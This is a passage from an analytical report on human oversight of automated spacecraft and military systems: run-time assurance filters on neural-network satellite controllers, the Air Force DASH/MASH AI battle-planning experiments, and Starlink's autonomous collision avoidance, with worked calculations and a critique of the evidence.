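The second kind of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the spacecraft safe. It solves a small optimization problem in every cycle:

*u*_act = the *u* that minimizes ‖*u*_des − *u*‖²
subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0 for every limit

The first line measures how far a candidate command is from the one the network proposed. In the second, d*h*/d*t* is the margin's rate of change, which depends on the command. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. A spacecraft may therefore use up its margin quickly when it has plenty, but only slowly when it has little, and not at all when it is at the limit. If the thrusters can satisfy this condition from everywhere in the safe set, *h* is a control barrier function.

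Motion along a straight line shows how this works, if orbital forces are ignored. Suppose the closing speed may not exceed 0.2 m/s plus 0.01 m/s for each meter of distance. The deputy is 100 m from its target and closing at 1.1 m/s. The limit at that distance is 1.2 m/s, so the margin is

*h* = 0.2 + 0.01*d* − *v* = 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.1 = 0.1

The margin changes for two reasons. The distance shrinks by 1.1 m every second, which lowers the limit by 0.011 m/s, and any acceleration *a* toward the target raises the speed. Together,

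d*h*/d*t* = −0.011 − *a*

With α(*h*) = 0.1*h*, which is 0.01 here, the condition becomes −0.011 − *a* + 0.01 ≥ 0, or *a* ≤ −0.001. The filter allows only accelerations of −0.001 m/s² or less, where a minus sign means braking:

| Network's command (m/s²) | Filter's output (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| +0.050 (speed up) | −0.001 |
| 0 (coast) | −0.001 |
| −0.020 (brake) | −0.020 |

The deputy is still within its speed limit, but coasting would break the limit in about nine seconds. The filter replaces coasting with very light braking, which takes about 1% of the available thrust for a 12 kg satellite. If the network keeps commanding a coast, the filter brakes a little harder as needed, and the margin shrinks by about a tenth each second without reaching zero. A switching filter that looked one second ahead would let the deputy coast for nine seconds and then take over completely.

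Designers decide how early the filter steps in by choosing α. With α(*h*) = 0.2*h*, the bound in this example rises to +0.009, so the filter would let the deputy coast. The example's speed limit is also looser than the program's own, which allowed about 0.002 m/s per meter of distance. At 100 m, a STARS deputy could close at no more than about 0.4 m/s.

### Many limits at once

Besides the speed limit, Hobbs and colleagues list limits on collisions, distance from the chief, rate of turn, temperature, battery charge and fuel, among others. The deputy must keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the sun and be able to point its antenna at a ground station. It must also stay on a path that would not carry it into the chief if its thrusters failed. The optimization filter can handle most of these requirements together, because each adds one constraint to the same problem, whereas a filter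 that reacts to each danger separately might point a camera at the sun while avoiding the chief.

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs tested the motion limits in simulation with five deputies. They first used a controller designed to break these limits by driving all five deputies into the chief and later sending them too far away. The filter enforced every limit. They then ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each from different starting points. One central filter for all five deputies succeeded in every run, while a separate filter on each deputy succeeded in 90.95% of runs.

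All the failures involved a rule that no deputy may be where it would have to look into the sun to see another deputy. When each deputy had its own filter, that filter had the other deputies' positions but not their next actions. It assumed that every deputy could get out of the way at full thrust, but another limit sometimes prevented that. When the researchers dropped the rule, the separate filters also succeeded every time. The central filter avoids the problem but needs a working link to every deputy.

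The perfect score is limited evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb for test runs with no failures, 2,000 successes support a failure rate below about 0.15%, and only for starting points like those in the sample. The deputies also had no controller in these runs, so the runs did not test the filter with a network that kept steering a deputy toward a limit. The check on drifting after a thruster failure covered only 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit, so a deputy that drifts safely past the chief in that time could still hit it later.

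Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. One limit might require braking at 0.05 m/s² or more, while another forbids braking harder than 0.02 m/s². In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn (2024) handles such conflicts by adding "slack variables", numbers that allow a limit to be violated at a penalty. If the penalty is high for the first limit and low for the second, the filter relaxes the second. Someone has to set these penalties by deciding which limits matter more, much like choosing the weights in a telescope scheduler.

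The filter also has to finish its calculation in time. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues estimate that the inspection task needs at most ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. They ran the network and the standard optimization filter together on two commercial chips and one built to tolerate radiation. The slowest of several thousand runs on the commercial chips took 15 milliseconds, and runs on the radiation-tolerant chip took at most 2. Hobbs and colleagues report a maximum "well below 2 milliseconds" on both kinds of chip, which doesn't match these figures, but even 15 milliseconds is within the 100-millisecond limit.

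In one worse case, the filter took 148 milliseconds on a third commercial chip while running alone on random commands. A version designed to run less often needed a harder calculation, and on the radiation-tolerant chip it sometimes still had no answer after 60 seconds, when the researchers stopped it. In that time, a deputy closing at 0.4 m/s travels 24 m. A filter therefore needs a safe default for cycles when it has no answer yet.

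### Networks that come to depend on the filter

Engineers can also switch the filter on during training to prevent crashes, but the network may then never learn to avoid them. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. They used three tasks (balancing a pendulum, docking in two dimensions and docking in three), two learning algorithms and several kinds of filter. They trained ten controllers for each combination because chance plays a large part in reinforcement learning. They then tested every controller with the filter on and off.

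In some of the combinations, training included a small penalty for each step in which the filter intervened. These are the average success rates in docking for one algorithm and one type of switching filter:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
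| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, controllers trained without the penalty clearly depended on the filter. With the penalty, they depended on it less, but success with the filter on also fell. In three dimensions, the penalized controllers did equally well with or without the filter. On the pendulum, all the controllers succeeded with or without it.

Hobbs and colleagues later summarized the study as showing that agents "will become dependent" unless the reward discourages it. The study found only that controllers "sometimes" become dependent, and chance determined which of the ten did. The penalty was only a thousandth of the reward for docking, and nobody had tested whether a larger one would work better.

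Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results when they trained controllers without a filter and penalized them for breaking the limits. That is possible only in simulation, where crashes do no damage. For training on real hardware, they recommend using the filter with a penalty.

Dependence on the filter may not matter if the filter will always be there in flight, and research on other machines suggests that training with one can even help. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of simulated vehicles, performance fell when the researchers added a filter to a controller trained without one, because the controller had not adapted to it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found worse results on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a small drone after removing the filter. A controller trained without a filter may keep pushing against the filter's limits and make no progress.

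But operators can change the STARS filter's limits during the mission and switch some of them off, so a network that learned to rely on a particular speed limit may behave badly once an operator relaxes it. Dependence on the filter also hides weak networks. Suppose two networks each fly 100 inspections without breaking a limit, but the filter intervenes five times for one and 4,000 times for the other. Their safety records are identical, but only the first network flew safely with little help. An operator choosing between them needs to know the number of interventions as well as the number of violations.

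### What a proof can add

A filter would be less important if engineers could prove that the network itself is safe. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford tried to prove this for a network that controls docking in two dimensions. Hobbs and colleagues report that they proved that the deputy would eventually dock from any starting point in a bounded region around the chief, and that it would never dock too fast.

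This is much harder than bounding the output of a single neuron. A docking takes many steps, and each command changes the state on which the network bases the next one. The proof has to cover every possible path, and small uncertainties grow along the way. In two dimensions, position and velocity are only four numbers. If a proof split the range of each into 50 pieces, it would have about 6 million combinations to cover. For the 11 inputs of the inspection network, it would have about 5 billion billion. Real methods are more efficient, but the computation they need also grows steeply as inputs are added. In October 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, whose lead author had directed STARS, still described such proofs as impractical for complex spacecraft control.

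The first of the two proofs covers task completion, which no filter can guarantee. A filter can keep a deputy from crashing, but it can't make the deputy finish its inspection. A network that only hovered at a safe distance would never trigger the filter. For problems larger than docking, operators have to rely on tests to know whether the network will do its job.

### The operator's screen

The team designed its interface over several rounds with guardians and the engineers who built the algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues show the interface as mockups, although a prototype controlled simulated satellites in the laboratory.

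One window lists the safety limits as tiles. The operator can drag a tile up or down to change its priority, type in a value, or turn the limit off. Presumably, the ranking decides which limit the filter relaxes when it can't satisfy them all. A help card explains each limit with a drawing. The operator can also set some limits on a picture, for instance by dragging the minimum battery level.

A second screen shows a timeline of the filter's interventions, with the reason for each. In one example, the filter intervened to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. Before a mission, the operator can also say whether time or fuel matters more and see several predicted paths, each from a different algorithm. The operator then chooses one or enters a plan by hand. The designers wanted operators to know what the system did, why, and what it would probably do next.

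Nearly all of the operator's control is over the filter. The team had hoped to let operators change the network's goals during a mission, for example from speed to saving fuel, but the method was not ready. Operators can choose a more cautious or more aggressive network, but once it is flying they can do little to direct it except replace or override it. The division of control is therefore fairly clear, since people decide what the satellite must not do and the network controls almost everything else.

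Changing a limit in flight can leave the spacecraft in violation of it. In the straight-line example, suppose the deputy is at 100 m, closing at 1.1 m/s, when the operator halves the allowance per meter. The limit drops from 1.2 to 0.7 m/s, so the deputy is now 0.4 m/s too fast. The filter's guarantee no longer applies, because it covers only a spacecraft that starts within its limits. The same formula now requires braking at about 0.046 m/s², which the thrusters can manage, but 20 seconds later the deputy would still be about 0.05 m/s over the new limit. An interface could warn the operator about this before accepting the change.

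The case for filtering an operator's own commands is less clear. It is technically possible, because the filter works the same way whatever the source of a command. In a test at Georgia Tech, a person with a joystick tried to point a platform into a forbidden zone, and the filter kept it out. The filter would also catch a typing error in a scripted command. But if it is acting on bad sensor data, an operator who has noticed the problem needs some way to bypass the filter.

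### Whether bounds earn trust

The best argument for the filter is that it makes a new controller easier to test. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes a "trust gap" in which nobody trusts a new controller because it has had too little testing, and nobody will test it properly because they don't trust it. A filter makes it less risky to fly the controller near its limits, where tests are most informative. It also saves test time by correcting bad commands so that the test can continue. Operators would then have a track record to judge, which seems a sounder basis for trust than the filter's mathematics alone.

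The filter's safety guarantee applies only to a model of the spacecraft. The STARS equations of motion are an approximation for short distances around a chief in a circular orbit, and the inspection simulations assumed that the deputy always pointed at the chief. The guarantee could fail if a thruster delivered half the expected force. The program also worked on filters that tolerate disturbances up to a known size, which helps when engineers can say how large the errors might be.

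Wrong measurements are just as serious. Suppose the deputy's sensors understate its closing speed by 0.6 m/s, the size of the velocity error on DART. In the straight-line example, the filter would receive a speed of 0.5 m/s when the true speed was 1.1 m/s. It would calculate a margin of 0.7 instead of 0.1, and would let the network accelerate toward the target at up to 0.065 m/s² when the deputy should be braking. The filter would be working as designed, and the timeline would show no intervention. DART's collision avoidance software failed in much the same way.

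The filter also would not react if the deputy inspected the wrong satellite or took useless pictures from a safe distance, because neither breaks a limit.

An operator should therefore trust the filter to enforce particular limits while its sensors work, and judge the network separately on whether it gets the job done. A single label such as "safety-assured" could easily lead operators to confuse the two and trust the network more than its record justifies. The timeline might help operators distinguish them, but it might also add to the confusion if operators see a long row of successful interventions and conclude that the system can handle anything.

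Only tests with operators could settle this. Hobbs and colleagues planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators to find out whether the interface improves the operators' awareness and calibrates their trust, and said they did not yet know where the combined system would fall on the trust readiness scale. No results from that study seem to have been published. The guardians who advised on the design gave useful opinions about what they wanted to see, but like the MACHINA interviewees, they were not relying on the system to do their jobs.

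The laboratory tests that took place were about engineering. At the laboratory's LINCS facility, the network and the filter controlled small drones that reproduced the motion of satellites in orbit at a reduced scale. The drones never followed their simulated orbits perfectly, so the tests exposed the software to realistic errors. The combined system kept performing its task and stayed within its limits.

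A network adapted from STARS research has since flown on a CubeSat, probably in the flight that AFRL announced in July 2026. According to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, the network set the directions in which the satellite should point, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned it. The satellite had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the sun. Before the flight, engineers ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight that included the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands. They also showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

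In orbit, the network behaved much as it had on the ground. When the sun came close to the target direction, it turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds it correctly gave up the target on its own to keep the sun out of view. The engineers deferred a full account of the filter's performance to a later paper. A filter at this level can do less than the one STARS designed for thrusters, because it can change where the satellite is told to point but can't directly limit the force of a turn.

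The flight data do include a result for BetterNet, a watchdog that uses the activity of the network's neurons to estimate the chance that the network will meet its requirements. Engineers fitted it to simulations and then applied it to the flight data. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. With that much notice, an operator could postpone an observation or choose another satellite for it. But this was one event, of a kind that the simulations had already covered, so it doesn't show whether the watchdog would give any warning in a situation that nobody had simulated.

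## Operators and developers working together in the DASH and MASH experiments

In a series of Air Force experiments in Las Vegas, operators use unfinished AI planning tools on simulated combat problems while the developers sit behind them and change the software. This gives operators a larger part in development than guardians had with the STARS interface, where they gave opinions on the design. The Air Force held three of these two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in 2025. In May 2026 it held a larger one called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which linked several kinds of tool and was the first to include guardians in the crews.

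### Three linked decisions

The sprints use a model of military command that Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force in 2022. It splits command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Companies can write a small program for a single decision in a week or two because the problem is narrow.

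MASH automated three of the 13, as Henley (2026) explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*:

1. **Perceive actionable entity.** The software recommends what can be done about a target.
2. **Match effectors.** For each possible action, it ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry it out.
3. **Generate battle courses of action.** For each match, it adds the supporting capabilities needed from start to finish, which makes a full plan.

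Suppose an enemy satellite is about to pass over a group of friendly ships and report their position. One tool lists possible actions, such as jamming the satellite's radio link or moving the ships. Another ranks the jammers that could reach the link. A third builds a plan around the best jammer, including when to switch it on, which sensor will check that it is working, and which friendly satellites use nearby frequencies.

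Errors add up along such a chain, as they do over an AI agent's many steps. Omissions also carry forward. If an action is missing from the list of actions, no later tool can find a jammer for it. At MASH, the three tools in each simulation came from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

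A single decision by the software may be simple enough for operators to second-guess, which is the safeguard Luke Cropsey described to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Second-guessing is much harder when an operator sees only the finished plan from three linked tools.

### How a sprint works

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first sprint, held in April 2025. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment to set a baseline. They then worked through similar but not identical scenarios with the prototypes and told the developers what to change.

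MASH had six company teams and one military team. The organizers asked the airmen and guardians to use the tools and to look for flaws in the tools' reasoning. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the research laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time.

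That week also gave the crews practice. The first sprint's comparison has the same weakness, because the crews got the software after the baseline, when they knew the job better. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew five times faster in a week, but it could account for part of the gain.

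Working side by side should produce better software, because crews know things that programmers would not think to ask about. It also fits the tools to the people and scenarios in the experiment, so a squadron that did not take part may find them less useful.

### The results

Most of the published figures come from the military's own accounts. These include Henley's account of the first sprint, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) on DASH 2, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* on DASH 3.

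| Sprint | Decision | Speed | Number of options | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can be done | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon fits | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full plan | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No figure | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
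| MASH, May 2026 | All three | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | More in the second week, no figure | Better in the second week, no figure |

In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to review those for a single problem. In practice the operator will read the top few, so how the software ranks the solutions matters more than how many it finds.

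Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, gave a less flattering account of DASH 2. The tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes, but some of the tools' plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that people find such subtle errors harder to catch than absurd ones.

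Claude blamed the two-week development period, which left no time for checks. That is plausible, since one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. AI has improved a good deal since then, so newer tools probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is harder for operators to stay alert for mistakes that are rare.

### 97% against 48%

The Air Force published the most quoted result, from DASH 3, in January 2026. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the sprints, explained its limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

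Most of the human planners had trained for air operations. The organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal, and pressed them to solve these within an hour. One airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained.

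The company with the winning tool had carefully prepared the data by putting the numbers into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's planning time of under a minute does not include that work, which somebody would have to repeat for a new crisis with new data.

The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and judges rate 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. The Air Force has not said how many plans the judges rated or how the other tools did, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 97% is luck.

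The simulation also could not fully model weather, so the staff announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but the sprint did not thoroughly test for the kind of mistake Claude had described, in which a tool fails to account for how clouds affect a sensor.

The gap is still large after these allowances. Many officers would also face problems outside their training in a real war across air, sea and space, so the test was hard on people but not unrealistic. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help a crew working outside its training, but little evidence of how the tool would compare with experienced guardians planning a type of satellite operation they had rehearsed many times. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

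### Catching errors and trusting the tools

The organizers measured speed, counted plans and rated their quality. They have not published how often operators caught a bad plan, or whether operators trusted the tools as much as they should. The 97% figure is for the tool's plans before operators accepted or rejected them.

An operator's checking can matter as much as the software. Take 100 recommendations of which 30 are bad, as with the 70% figure from DASH 2. These are the results if the operator never rejects a good one:

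| Share of bad recommendations the operator catches | Bad ones that get through | Share of accepted recommendations that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30% |
| Half | 15 | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 3 | 4% |

The DASH 3 crews may not have been good at checking plans, since fewer than half of their own were viable. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but an officer who doesn't know that a sensor fails in cloud will miss that problem in both tasks.

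The evidence on trust is anecdotal. Henley writes that trust in the tools "steadily increased" during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first, came to trust the system more and described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that were a good foundation to build on. Treating such output as a draft seems about right. But if crews' trust rose equally for all seven teams' tools, it probably rose too much for some.

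At MASH, operators used every company's software through the same interface. That makes the tools easier to learn, but it could also make it harder for operators to judge how much to trust each one. An operator who has learned that one company's program doesn't account for the weather needs to know when that program is running. Labeling each recommendation with the name of the program that produced it would be enough.

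Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2 that may provide better evidence, but the published account gives only a general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while "keeping humans at the center". A future sprint could plant faulty plans among the good ones, count how many the crews accept, and have crews rate their confidence in each plan. That would measure automation bias directly without new technology.

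Analysis of MASH was still under way in July 2026, when Ohlund told DefenseScoop that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results on speed. The Air Force held another sprint that month, with a guardian leading the crew. Henley's September article *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software showed operators and developers measurements from each trial as they worked. Frost said the data confirmed that airmen and guardians face the same basic mental demands. Henley gives no figures for errors caught or for trust, and the Air Force does not seem to have published a fuller analysis of MASH since.

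The July sprint also used ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic, but the plans are harder to score because two experienced judges may disagree about which is better. A figure such as 97% would then depend much more on who rated the plans.

The US Army has run similar experiments with generative AI. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) call the technology's true effect on human cognition and decision-making "unexplored".

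### Who writes the menu

Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but prepares the options for a general who does. Ohlund wants computers to prepare those options instead and give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". Zall adds that a rich set of options can counteract human biases, and that people would have more time for moral questions and creative solutions.

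Commanders already choose from options that other people write, and a tired staff that produces three plans in 16 minutes leaves things out. A tool that offers ten workable plans might well include one that nobody on the staff would have thought of.

The objection is that whoever selects the options a commander sees also influences the decision. An article from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI "can quietly shrink command choice by filtering options before leaders decide". The commander keeps formal authority but approves a result without having examined the alternatives.

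The sprints' own definitions partly support the objection. In DASH 1, the software had to determine which actions were "possible, permissible, and desirable". Whether a jammer can reach a satellite is a question of fact, and whether the rules of engagement allow its use is at least partly a matter of applying written rules. But whether jamming is desirable depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, so software that drops undesirable actions before anyone sees them has already made part of the commander's decision. In the example of the ships, it might never offer the option of letting the satellite pass and watching what the enemy does next, because its database lists weapons and waiting uses none. MACHINA's future operators had a similar worry when they refused to let software set priorities.

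A commander who is free to reject the whole menu may still be influenced by it. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* tested three versions of a flight-planning tool on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. Suggestions the computer made early in a person's own thinking affected how that person understood the situation and compared the alternatives, and a poor suggestion could lead to a poor decision. The study covered airline planning rather than combat, but a commander with less time and less information seems unlikely to be more resistant to this influence.

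The wording of a plan also matters, because one that "saves eight of ten ships" sounds better than one that "loses two of ten". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* cites psychological research on such framing and sets a useful standard for real deliberation. Operators must be able to assess and compare the machine's plans, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. A machine that produces ten plans in eight seconds can meet that standard if the commander spends the 16 minutes saved comparing them, but not if everyone expects an answer immediately.

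The comparison between software and a staff officer is weakest after the briefing. A general can ask an officer what the staff rejected and why, knows from experience which officers are too cautious, and can turn to someone who disagrees. Software could provide some of this by listing the options it discarded, with reasons. The research laboratory's linking program might also let two companies' tools work on the same problem, which would give the commander a second opinion as long as the tools did not rely on the same data and miss the same things.

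The flight-planning study suggests it would also help for commanders to sketch their own plan before they open the menu. This takes a few minutes, which is practical in many satellite operations but often too long in missile defense.

Claude expects that a person will have to decide "at some point along the decision pathway", and the timing matters a great deal. A commander who sees only the finished plan gets the software's choice of action and everything built on it. If the commander instead chooses among the possible actions before any software matches weapons to them, the list is still short and the question is mostly about aims. The tools could then plan how to carry out the chosen action.

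## Automatic collision avoidance on Starlink satellites

Unlike the Air Force's planning tools, which left the choice of a plan to people, SpaceX's Starlink satellites avoid collisions without waiting for anyone's approval. They are the largest working example of a fast, routine loop that people have handed to machines. In its July filing to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the satellites, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to the end of May, or about one every 76 seconds. The average satellite maneuvered every eight to ten days.

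### From tracking data to a maneuver

Collision avoidance starts with the US military. The 18th Space Defense Squadron in California maintains the catalog of objects in orbit, and the 19th, in Dahlgren, Virginia, looks for pairs that will pass close to each other. NASA's handbook for satellite operators divides conjunction assessment into screening (finding the close approaches), risk assessment (working out which are dangerous) and mitigation, which usually means a maneuver. The military does only the screening for private companies, and it cannot order anyone to move a satellite. Major General DeAnna Burt, then a senior commander at US Space Command, preferred to call the work "space traffic awareness" instead of traffic management, according to SpaceNews.

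The military opened its collision warning service to all operators after a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one in 2009. Two members of the 18th Squadron, quoted by Defense Daily, wrote that their main job is still to support space defense. By 2023 the 19th Squadron was issuing about 600,000 warning messages a day, three times as many as in 2020, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page by the German space agency DLR.

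Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023), a paper by NASA and SpaceX engineers, describe what Starlink does with those messages:

1. Each satellite works out its own position and sends it down. Software on the ground predicts the satellite's path, including planned maneuvers and the uncertainty in the prediction, and SpaceX posts the result on the military's website, Space-Track.
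2. Every eight hours the 19th Squadron screens the path. Its software moves a large imaginary volume along it and creates a message for each object that enters. The message gives both objects' predicted positions, speeds and uncertainties at their closest approach.
3. SpaceX sends the messages up to the satellite. Because the volume is large, they also cover objects that would matter only if the satellite changed course.
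4. About every ten minutes, software on the satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours and checks it against the messages.
5. If the risk of a collision is too high, the software changes the path and checks again, until it finds one that is safe.
6. The satellite reports the new plan to the ground when it next can, and fires its thrusters at the planned time.

The same software plans the small burns that keep each satellite in its slot. Those plans become fixed 12 hours ahead, and after that only the collision avoidance part can change them.

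SpaceX has since added its own tracking. Its satellites carry star trackers, cameras that determine which way a satellite is pointing and also detect passing objects. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, nearly 30,000 star trackers make about 30 million detections a day, and the system screens for conjunctions within minutes. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that the company opened the system to outside operators in August.

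In an example SpaceX gives from late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 meters from another operator's satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite maneuvered without notice, which cut the expected distance to about 60 meters. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance maneuver. SpaceX suggests that a system that needed human approval might have been too slow.

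That seems doubtful for a single event, since a person on duty could have approved one maneuver in the roughly four hours that remained. The number of events is a better argument. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each maneuver, SpaceX would need four reviewers on duty at all times. It could afford them, but they would spend every shift approving burns against tiny risks, and Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests they would soon stop checking.

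Neither Hejduk and colleagues nor SpaceX mentions machine learning when describing the system. The steps they describe don't need it, because the software predicts orbits from physics, compares the estimated collision risk with a threshold and searches for a better path. SpaceX may use learned software, for instance to pick out faint objects in star tracker images, but it has not said so. Starlink is therefore good evidence that people can delegate decisions with clear rules to software on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence about giving the same authority to a neural network.

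### Calculating the probability

The most important number in the loop is the probability of collision. Two objects in low orbit usually pass each other at several kilometers per second, so the calculation can use straight-line paths and only the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. Let *d* be the predicted miss distance in that plane, *σ* the combined uncertainty of the two positions (here assumed equal in both directions), and *R* the sum of the objects' radii. The objects collide if the true miss distance is less than *R*.

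If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a hit is roughly the height of the curve at distance *d* times the area of a circle of radius *R*:

P ≈ (1/2π*σ*²)·exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) × π*R*² = (*R*²/2*σ*²)·exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

This works when *R* is much smaller than *σ*. If *R* is 10 m, *σ* is 200 m and *d* is 500 m, the first factor is 100/80,000 = 0.00125 and the second is exp(−3.125) ≈ 0.044, so the probability is about 5.5 in 100,000.

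Most operators maneuver when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, the threshold that NASA recommends, so they would stay put. SpaceX's threshold is 3 in 10 million, and a Starlink satellite would move. These are the results for the same miss distance with better and worse tracking:

| Uncertainty *σ* | Probability of collision | Usual threshold | Starlink's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million | Stay | Stay |
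| 200 m | 5.5 in 100,000 | Stay | Move |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | Move | Move |
| 1,000 m | 4.4 in 100,000 | Stay | Move |
| 15,000 m | 2.2 in 10 million | Stay | Stay |

Halving the uncertainty from 200 m to 100 m makes the collision probability about 3,000 times smaller, even though neither object has changed course. New measurements often have this effect, and NASA notes that most conjunctions fall to a low risk before the closest approach, so an operator who waits may not have to move the satellite. But a late maneuver requires a larger change in speed. A change of one centimeter per second shifts a satellite about 1,300 m along its orbit after 12 hours, but only about 300 m after three.

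As the uncertainty grows, the probability first rises. It then falls, as the bottom of the table shows, because the possible positions spread over such a large area that any particular one becomes unlikely. A low probability can therefore mean either that the objects will almost certainly miss or that their positions are poorly known. Once *σ* exceeds about 700 m, the formula gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 even for a predicted direct hit.

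A low threshold is one protection against this, since in this example Starlink's satellites would keep maneuvering until *σ* reached about 13 km. SpaceX also uses miss-distance criteria but does not specify them. NASA tells operators to check first whether the data are good enough to act on, because a maneuver based on bad data can raise the risk.

The right threshold also depends on what a maneuver costs. Moving is worthwhile if the probability of a collision times its cost is greater than the cost of the maneuver. Suppose, using invented prices, that a collision would cost $500 million in lost satellites and debris. If a maneuver costs $150 in fuel and lost service, the break-even probability is 3 in 10 million. If it costs $50,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000. Two sensible operators can therefore have very different thresholds. The consequences of a collision also matter.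 The Journal of Space Commerce's *Industry Leaders Unveil Expanded Orbital Safety Standards* reports that new industry standards recommend a threshold of 1 in 100,000 where a collision would create more than 50 pieces of debris.

With a threshold as low as Starlink's, nearly all maneuvers are unnecessary. If the average probability beforehand were 1 in 100,000, the 207,152 maneuvers would have prevented about two collisions. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) reports that Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, complains that satellites are "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel. He is probably right that most of the collisions they avoid would not have happened. Petrov's alarm in 1983 was also almost certain to be false, because real attacks, like real collisions, are so rare. But acting on that alarm could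 have helped start a war, whereas an unnecessary Starlink maneuver uses a little fuel.

### Bad data and satellites that move

SpaceX reported 22 events in six months in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. It attributes all of them to missing, late or poor data, and none to the software's choice of maneuver:

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
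| Newly launched satellites that nobody had yet tracked or screened properly | 5 |
| Space-Track outages that delayed warnings | 3 |
| Maneuvering satellites whose operators gave poor position data or none | 2 |

This account comes from the company itself and omits how close the objects came. Still, it is consistent with the case of DART, whose collision avoidance software also failed because of its inputs. The outages also show that Starlink depended on the Space Force's warnings in 2026 despite its own tracking.

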